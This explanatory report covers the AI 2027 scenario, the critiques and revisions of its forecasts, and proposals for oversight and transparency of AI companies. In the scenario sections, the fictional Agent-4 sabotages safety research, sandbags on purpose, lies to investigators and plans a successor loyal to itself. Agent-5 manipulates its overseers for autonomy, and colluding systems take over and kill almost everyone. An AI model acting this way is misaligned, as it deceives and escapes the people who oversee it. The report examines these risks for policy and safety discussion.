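# AI 2027 and the AI Futures Project on how governments should respond to automated AI research

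## How does automated AI research lead to a government crisis in AI 2027?

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a largely month-by-month story about how artificial intelligence might develop up to 2030. In the story, a US company builds AI systems that can do AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of designing, training and testing new AI systems. These systems speed up the research, which produces better systems, in a loop that people in the field call an intelligence explosion, or takeoff. By the end of 2027 the company has artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The US government follows the research from a distance for most of the year. In October 2027, after a memo leaks to the press and with a Chinese rival two months behind, officials have to help decide whether to keep using a system that may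 be working against its makers.

The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit, published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the nonprofit's founder and the scenario's lead author, worked at OpenAI until he broke with the company in mid-2024. He was already known for a 2021 blog post that foresaw $100 million training runs and US controls on chip exports. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who worked on the computing and security forecasts; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

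The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting from the present day and asking what would happen next until the scenario reached an ending. The group then scrapped the draft and started over, several times. About 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people informed the result.

The year in the title is the one the authors considered most likely, but their median estimates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and that the rest of the team expected it later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. The authors also consider the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than what follows, because it mostly extends existing trends. They think the events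 of 2027 could plausibly unfold about five times faster or slower.

### The research loop at OpenBrain

AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it. In late 2025, its leaders focus on building AI that is good at AI research because they think automating the most research will get them ahead of both the other US companies and China. AI 2027 tracks OpenBrain's progress with four milestones.

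| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every cognitive task in AI research, including choosing what to study | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
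| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task much better than the best human | December 2027 |

AI 2027 measures the speed of AI research with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work with AI yields as much progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run. It excludes growth in computing power, which AI 2027 says accounts for about half of AI progress.

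The multiplier measures speed relative to human researchers working alone, and the rapid progress at a high multiplier cannot last. Suppose human researchers alone would halve the cost of training a given model every year and run out of improvements after five to ten years. At 100x, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, and the improvements would run out in about 18 to 37 days.

In early 2026, Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's research to 1.5 times its pace without AI. By January 2027, an improved Agent-1 raises this multiplier to 2x, and its successor, Agent-2, raises it to 3x. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at building and running experiments, but it only matches a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at deciding which ones to run. OpenBrain uses Agent-2 internally and does not release it. Agent-3, the superhuman coder, arrives in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it,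 equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed, and the multiplier rises to 4x.

That looks like a small gain for so much labour. Lifland explained why in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (2025), by Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, an episode of the Lawfare podcast. AI research takes coding skill, computing power and what the authors call research taste, which is judgement about which experiments to run and how to read the results. A superhuman coder makes it practical to run experiments that used to take too long to code, and it catches bugs that would have spoiled a run. But the experiments still need chips, which extra coders don't provide, and fast coding doesn't help much in picking the right experiment. Research taste lags behind in the scenario because feedback on it comes slowly and there is less data to train on. The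 4x figure is the authors' uncertain best guess.

By June the multiplier is 10x. Because coding is automated, OpenBrain can quickly produce practice tasks for the skills that Agent-3 lacks. In one such task, a thousand copies have to work together to solve an open research problem with a few hundred chips. The company uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments. Human researchers still contribute some taste and planning, and research would slow by half without them.

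In AI 2027, making algorithmic progress ten times faster makes overall AI progress only about five times faster, because computing power still grows at its usual rate. Suppose an ordinary year brings one unit of progress, half from algorithms and half from added computing power. After the speed-up, algorithms contribute five units and computing power still contributes half a unit, for a total of 5.5.

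Agent-4, the superhuman AI researcher, appears in September. A single copy at human speed does better AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human speed. OpenBrain now makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, a multiplier of about 50x. This is again far below the growth in labour because a shortage of chips still limits experiments.

Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developer intended. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks. A small part rewarded honesty, but where no one could check the answer, a merely convincing claim scored as well as a true one. AI 2027 describes a system that pursues research progress and treats its rules the way a profit-minded chief executive treats regulation. It quietly sabotages some safety research and plans to design the next system, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than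 the company.

OpenBrain's monitoring picks up signs of this. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety tasks, which suggests they had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also repeatedly detect thoughts about takeover and deception, sometimes during unrelated work. The safety researchers write a memo about this evidence.

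### What officials learn, and when

OpenBrain first briefs the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute on Agent-2 in February 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland said the company does this because it wants the government's help and does not want officials to find out later that it had been hiding something. The officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability, which is only a little below that of the best humans, and thousands of copies can run at once. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. One cabinet member suggests nationalisation, but others call it premature. The President defers to advisers from the tech industry, who warn that nationalisation would ruin a valuable company, and he settles for extra security terms in OpenBrain's defence contract.

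China then steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company in the scenario, but they do little damage. Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team, and their first priority is to prevent another theft. The government stays focused on security for months.

In May the defence contract starts requiring security clearances for everyone who works on the models. The vetting sidelines or removes some non-Americans, some people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathisers, who it is feared might blow the whistle. It misses one remaining spy. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but OpenBrain defined deployment as release outside the company, so the institute isn't told about the important models used only internally.

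In July, the other US companies realise they cannot keep up with OpenBrain and push for immediate regulation to slow it down. The push fails because the President already backs OpenBrain. OpenBrain announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence. It also releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3, a week after giving Agent-3-mini to outside safety testers.

It is the pace that finally convinces the White House, in August, when the multiplier stands at 25x. Officials had found a doubling or tripling of research speed easy to dismiss, as if the company had hired some good personal assistants. Now they tighten chip export controls and wiretap OpenBrain's employees, which catches the spy. They also draw up contingency plans:

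- The Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, could transfer the trailing companies' data centres to OpenBrain. That would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.
- The Pentagon prepares for strikes on Chinese data centres as a last resort.
- A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI escapes control. It gets as far as an emergency shutdown system for data centres.
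- Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty, but most officials would rather widen the American lead, and Chinese overtures lead nowhere.

In September the safety team asks OpenBrain's leaders to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but the leaders hesitate. In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public learns of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress subpoenas administration officials, executives and members of the safety team. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in.

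The administration has grown nervous about both OpenBrain's power and its AI. It amends the company's contract to create an Oversight Committee, a joint management body that includes several government employees alongside company leaders. The administration also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when staff protest. The worried researchers then urge the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. The chief executive proposes a compromise that would add safety training and closer monitoring while letting work continue at almost full speed.

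### Two votes of six to four

The story splits here into two endings. The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 gives the committee the evidence that will earn it more autonomy. China, frightened, offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, but the President refuses because OpenBrain's leaders tell him that America is winning. The government uses its powers mostly to speed things up. It puts Agent-5 into the military and waives red tape in special economic zones where AI directs the building of robots and weapons. In 2029 the American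 and Chinese systems, both misaligned, arrange a peace deal that installs a joint successor loyal to neither country, and in 2030 that successor kills almost everyone. Kokotajlo told Frazier and colleagues that nobody controlled the AIs in this ending.

In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain shuts off the shared memory that the copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers, which increases its expertise on the problem fivefold. The researchers question isolated copies about their past work and catch them in contradictory lies, which is enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research by 20x, compared with 70x for Agent-4, and OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent shrinks.

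To protect what is left of the lead, the President takes up the August plan in November. He uses the Defense Production Act to close the advanced AI projects of the five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders agree in exchange for a place in the merged project, and AI 2027 says in a note that their cooperation makes the step legally and politically possible. DeepCent still catches up by December, but OpenBrain now has five times its computing power. The committee grows to five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Any change to the document that sets the AIs' goals and rules now needs the full committee's approval, and every member can read the logs of the other members' dealings with the models, so that nobody can plot in private with a superintelligent adviser. The resulting AIs are aligned, and America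 eventually prevails over China.

The committee then controls the most powerful technology in existence, though no one elected it to that role. It lets the 2028 election run more or less fairly. *AI 2027* leaves open what happens next. The members might surrender control to Congress and eventually to the public, or they might use the AIs to make their own power permanent. Alexander called the default outcome "technofeudalism" in Astral Codex Ten.

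### Why the response comes late

For most of 2027, officials rely on OpenBrain for what they know about its systems. In a margin note, Kokotajlo and colleagues count the people with full knowledge of Agent-2, excluding spies, as 200 at the company, of whom 10 work on alignment, and 50 in government, of whom 5 come from the AI Safety Institute. When the President asks in August whether the systems are really on America's side, OpenBrain assures him that they are fully obedient. Congress and the courts could in theory step in, but AI 2027 judges them too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. Officials depend on OpenBrain in this way until a leak, which the clearances in May were supposed to prevent, leads to a committee and a vote that would not otherwise have happened.

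As the year goes on, OpenBrain also gets further during each month its overseers hesitate, from ten months' worth of algorithmic progress in June to about four years' worth in September. In February the President holds off on major action, which would have been an unremarkable choice in most industries. Eight months later, his officials are arguing about a system that hardly anyone at the company can follow.

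China's theft in February leaves OpenBrain with a lead of about two months by late summer, so any serious pause would use up the whole lead. Officials who believe that losing the race would be catastrophic can therefore justify rejecting every cautious option, and in the race ending they continue to do so even after China has asked to stop the race.

The evidence is the hardest part, because each anomaly has an innocent explanation. The probes produce false alarms, and a system that does safety research sometimes has good reason to think about deception. Investigators get proof only in the slowdown ending, after OpenBrain has isolated Agent-4's copies and given them time to question the copies. The committee would therefore have to slow down before it could get the evidence that justifies slowing down. Even this scenario is optimistic, because the authors think it very plausible that nobody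 would have caught Agent-4 at all.

The crisis depends partly on the assumption that OpenBrain has a clear lead. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several US companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and it presents a new scenario in which two rivals trail OpenBrain by one month. Officials would then have more than one company to learn from, but they would find it harder to arrange a slowdown because a pause at one company would give another the lead.

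AI 2027 does not offer either ending as a plan. It favors the slowdown choice over the race choice, but does not endorse many of the actions in either branch, and it says the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about how quickly researchers can solve alignment. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried for a while to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but could not find one whose geopolitics seemed realistic. The published slowdown ending is the team's best guess at how people might muddle through with a good deal of luck. The team said its policy recommendations, which it left for later work, would be quite different.

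## How sound are the forecasts behind the scenario?

Officials in AI 2027 have so little time because of two forecasts that the AI Futures Project published with the story. The timelines forecast estimates when a company will build a superhuman coder, and the takeoff forecast estimates how quickly that leads to superintelligence. Both rely mostly on judgement, with a little data. The project has since revised its dates repeatedly, first to later years and then, during 2026, back towards 2027.

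### Two routes to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates the date in two ways. One extends the trend in AI systems' time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found that this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. From 2024 on it doubled about every three and a half months, though that figure came from few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months and started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, the level of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

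Jurkovic and Lifland then had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of human work. Lifland's was six months of real work, which he converted to ten years on METR's tasks and timings. They also had to guess whether the horizon would keep doubling at the same pace. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doublings, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to doublings that slow down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The model adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models in-house than they have released. Both forecasters' median dates for a superhuman coder fell in 2027.

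Lifland puts more weight on the second route. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that METR built, and estimates when AI will match the best humans on them. It then adds time for the differences between those tasks and the real job. Lifland and Jurkovic also consulted professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch. The medians below are in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

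| What AI still has to master after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that take humans about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions, with no tests to check against | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
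| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The uncertainty around these numbers is enormous. Lifland's 80% interval for the first row runs from 2 to 144 months.

The simulation completes the list faster than the table suggests, because AI should speed up research more as it improves. The speed-up rises gradually to the superhuman coder's AI R&D progress multiplier, for which Jurkovic's median was 5.5x and Lifland's 8.5x. This method gave median dates of 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. After considering factors outside the models, such as geopolitics, the forecasters moved their medians to 2028, 2030 and 2033. The scenario's date of March 2027 is earlier than all three, but it falls within Lifland's 80% interval, which ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

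### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

The takeoff forecast estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, then divides that time by the speed-up that AI provides. If humans alone would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, the step would take one year at a speed-up of 4x and less than five months at 10x. The speed-up grows along the way, so the real figure would lie between the two. Later steps would take humans far longer, but by then the speed-up is so large that they can still take only weeks.

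Nobody has observed either of the two inputs. The usual objection is that a shortage of chips for experiments will make the speed-up smaller than forecast. AI 2027 already allows for such a shortage by setting the superhuman coder's multiplier at only 4x, but nobody knows how large the allowance should be.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced both forecasts that December, treats the problem more explicitly. Better coding helps less as experiments run short of chips, so a fast takeoff usually depends on research taste improving faster than new ideas get harder to find. Some simulations went from full research automation to superintelligence in months, while in others the intelligence explosion stalled until the company obtained more computing power.

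With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from full coding automation to superintelligence within a year. He raised this to 30%, partly because a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. In AI 2027, which Lifland co-wrote, roughly the same progress takes nine months, so by his estimate its takeoff is among the fastest third of outcomes.

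### The curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long attack on the timelines forecast, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Titotal read the code as well as the write-up and focused on the accelerating curve.

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each one takes 10% less time than the last, the second takes 3.6 months and the third 3.24. Infinitely many doublings then take 4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months in total. The forecast itself uses 4.5 months for the first doubling, which raises the limit to 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon by the end of 2028, whatever time horizon it starts from.

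This makes the disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic almost irrelevant. Going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's 1.5 months takes about 10 doublings, and going to Lifland's ten years takes about 16. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, Jurkovic's target takes 45 months to reach and Lifland's takes 73. On the quickening curve, they take about 29 and 37 months, so making the target horizon 80 times as long adds only eight months. A Reddit user whom titotal credits changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

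Lifland's answer to this kind of test is that the settings should change together, because someone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also think the faster-than-exponential curve less likely. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why the curve deserved a probability of 40–45%. The authors argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one day to two. The counterargument in the critique was that AI learns from examples, and examples of very long tasks are scarce. METR's data could not settle the matter, because titotal fitted two different faster-than-exponential curves to the 11 data points about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other reached a horizon of a few months.

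The speed-ups before full automation had a separate problem. When titotal ran Jurkovic's version of the model backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of how much AI was helping researchers was 3–30%. In December 2025 the authors found a bug in the formula that overstated the speed-up midway to a superhuman coder. In their example, it gave about 3.1x instead of the intended 1.9x or so. Fixing it moved the median about nine months later. The intended formula never drops below 1x in the past, so the bug also explains at least part of the 66% figure.

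Two other findings concerned how the forecasts were presented. *AI 2027* included a graph of time horizons with a curve on which each doubling gets 15% easier. The model used 10%, and none of its runs had produced that curve. Alexander and Kokotajlo had nevertheless plotted new AI systems against it on social media and in Astral Codex Ten. The write-up also included a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would match the best humans, but the code never used it. The forecasters entered their own dates instead, which Lifland said the fit had informed.

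Lifland and Kokotajlo replied within days of publication. They apologised for the graph, withdrew one argument for the accelerating curve, agreed that the model might be better without RE-Bench, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They did not accept that the errors overturned their main conclusion, that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. That conclusion did not depend on a precise model, since their own intervals ran past 2050. The critique weakened it much less than it weakened the impression that detailed modelling had singled out 2027.

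### How the dates moved

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. Allowing for uncertainty in the 10% figure moved the median by only one month, though titotal thought it scandalous to leave that uncertainty out. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research moved it by 13 months on the first route and 8 on the second. The authors' lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding has since moved the forecast more than any argument about curves. It accounts for most of the three-to-five-year delay to full coding automation in the December 2025 model.

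In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought the dates forward again. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made a smaller change in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They acknowledged that the time-horizon method has huge weaknesses, because it is unclear which horizon corresponds to full coding automation and disagreements about the curve produce vastly different dates. They added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, their favourite, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how much faster engineers work with AI. This method tracks uplift above 1x, so going from 1.5x to 2x counts as one doubling and going from 2x to 3x as another.

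The largest shift came on 10 November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (SC) | Overall medians of 2028 (Jurkovic), 2030 (Lifland) and 2033 (FutureSearch) |
| May 2025 | SC | Lifland's two model medians move 18 and 15 months later, to February 2029 and March 2030 |
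| December 2025 | Full coding automation, or Automated Coder (AC) | Three to five years later than in the old model; Lifland's overall median is mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AC | Slightly earlier, with the new methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Medians from May to November 2027 |

The rows cover different milestones. An AC is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software staff. An SC must also be very fast and cheap enough to run in large numbers. A SAR has to choose research directions as well as the best humans do, so it normally comes after coding is automated. Forecasting a SAR in 2027 is therefore a stronger claim than forecasting an SC in the same year, and the change between August and November was bigger than it looks from the dates alone.

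### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with actual events. For each measurable prediction, they calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. In February 2026, overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on track. By July, preliminary new data had raised the figure to about 75%.

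Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario had AI rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The speed-up of AI research was also below the prediction, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of what it was in early 2025.

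The faulty graph affects the grade too. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that matches the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors had shared. The grade also depends on the method of averaging. Counting every prediction equally, instead of grouping them by type, gives a mean of 75% even on the February data. The authors graded their own predictions, but their headline figure uses the method that gives the lower score.

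If progress ran at 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, which leads them to put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Nine months later the same team concluded that real AI progress had moved ahead of the scenario. They based this mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

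Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. That lower figure could be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make some of the acceleration an illusion. It could also be because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

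METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the investigators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

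Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's numbers that AI had sped up progress by 1.7x, crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9, or roughly 0.7. This figure covers all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power. If algorithms supply half of progress, a 1.7x overall speed-up would require an AI R&D progress multiplier of about 2.4x. AI 2027 has OpenBrain passing that level in January 2027, when Agent-2 raises the multiplier to 3x. Lifland and colleagues' own comparison put reality even further ahead of the scenario, by five months. When they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7x figure, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

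Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause but not the compute used for experiments. In one model he cites, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by 1.24x with no extra help from AI. He considers such an increase in compute very likely because a company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more chips.

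He also distrusts what employees say about their own productivity. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported speed-ups of up to 12x. By his calculation, even a true 7x speed-up would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their headcount to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. He takes this to imply a speed-up of about 1.3x. But GPT-5.2 also helped researchers, so this figure understates the gain over working without AI.

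The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Tadepalli thinks DeepMind's return to the front rank shows that AI help does not decide the race. However, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since said that AI helping to build its successors is a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). An interview remark is weaker evidence than measurements, and this one leaves the size of the effect unknown. Even so, it makes the October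 report a poor basis for assuming that the speed-up is confined to Anthropic.

Even if AI research really does speed up, there would still be a gap between a SAR and AI that beats experts in every field. Tadepalli stresses that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, while many sceptics expect the delay to come later, because data in other domains is hard to collect. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of their update but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

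The authors have returned to 2027 for reasons that have little to do with their original model. In April 2025 the early dates depended heavily on a curve that reaches infinity by construction and a formula that exaggerated AI's help. In November 2026 they came mainly from an outside estimate of the speed-up at one company. A SAR in 2027 would support the authors' judgement that the year was a serious possibility, but it would not fix the flaw in the curve. The more careful replacement model has not done well so far either. It had lowered the expected speed-ups before full automation, and as late as August 2026 even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the team, gave less than a 4% chance of the 1.7x speed-up that the authors inferred from METR's report three months later. They have not yet worked out the reason for the mismatch.

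## What do the authors want AI companies to disclose, and to whom?

Kokotajlo called for more openness from AI companies before he published AI 2027. In October 2024, he and Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, set out a joint position in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Ball and Kokotajlo still disagreed about the bill, but both were deeply unsure how far AI would advance in the next decade, and both thought outsiders knew too little about what the companies were building.

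The leading companies all said that AI policy should be decided through democratic deliberation, yet they rarely published their most advanced research any more. Ball and Kokotajlo argued that people cannot deliberate about systems they have never heard of. A misinformed public might support misguided laws, or no laws when some were needed. A company could also build a world-changing system largely in secret, known only to its own staff and perhaps the top of the US government. They considered such an imbalance of power incompatible with a republic. Much of AI 2027 describes, month by month, how this could happen.

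### The four measures of 2024

Under the op-ed's proposals, a company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability in one of its systems, including unreleased systems. Its own safety plan would define what counted as major. The company would not have to explain how it achieved the capability, and it could report through the US AI Safety Institute, which could announce the capability without naming the company.

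Companies would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic already published such documents. They let users tell a malfunction from intended behaviour, and let outsiders find flaws in the principles themselves. Ball and Kokotajlo gave most weight to the democratic argument that people deserve to know what the AI in their economy and government is trained to do.

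The op-ed also asks companies to publish safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that an AI system will not cause catastrophic harm. Because these would cover systems that a company uses itself but has not released, companies could redact sensitive details. Safety cases would not need a regulator's approval. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted scientists and the public to be able to check them for flaws.

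The last measure is legal protection for whistleblowers, with the final version of SB 1047 as a starting point. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower law offered him little protection, because it mostly covers people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worry AI researchers aren't illegal.

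### Reporting how fast research is going

The op-ed mostly concerns individual systems, but officials in AI 2027 also misjudge the pace of research. *What you can do about AI 2027*, a 2025 post by the AI Futures Project, proposes two more measures for when companies are automating AI R&D. Government agencies and nonprofits would regularly interview the companies' top researchers. Companies would also report how much they estimate AI is speeding up their work, based on staff surveys and uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI.

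Asking for both makes sense. Surveys are quick, but people may overestimate their own speed-up, as Tadepalli suspects of Anthropic's staff. An uplift study is less prone to this error, though it covers only the tasks the researchers choose to test. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, suggested further measurements in an August 2026 report on automated research, including how often people still review the AI's work, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, and how far internal models are ahead of released ones.

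### A committee with subpoena power

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Nick Marsh proposes a Joint Select Committee on AGI (artificial general intelligence). Companies can turn down an interview, but the committee could compel them to answer. Most of the project's staff tentatively agree with the post.

The committee would be a small group from both houses of Congress, with its own specialist staff and perhaps a two-year term. It would investigate what the companies are doing and how the US should prepare for an intelligence explosion. It could hold hearings and subpoena company leaders, including for confidential information. Marsh thinks the existing science and commerce committees are too big and overburdened for the job, and that few of their members know the subject. He also thinks Congress has an advantage over the executive branch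 because its members hold a wide range of views, which helps against concentrated power, and they don't all leave when an administration does.

The idea gained support in late 2026. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate select committee (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In November, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, urging them to consider one. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, backed a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*), which is closer to Marsh's design. Senate Democrats were still debating the best approach on 20 November (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). They may not need a new committee to start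 asking questions, because Democrats gain control of both chambers, and with it the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

A committee that handles secrets might still leave the public uninformed. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that Schumer made a consequential mistake in 2023 by doing much of the Senate's AI work in private. Marsh wants members who can discuss classified material, so some sessions would have to be closed. Such a committee would improve Congress's own judgement more than it would help the public debate that Ball and Kokotajlo had in mind.

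### Total research transparency

The most radical proposal is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario the project recommends, in which the US and China agree to slow AI development. Under "total research transparency", anyone can see almost anything that a researcher at a leading AI company can see, including the algorithms, the code and the results of experiments and training runs. The main exceptions are the model weights, the record of a model's internal activity, and some training data and settings. Even the company's own researchers cannot view these directly.

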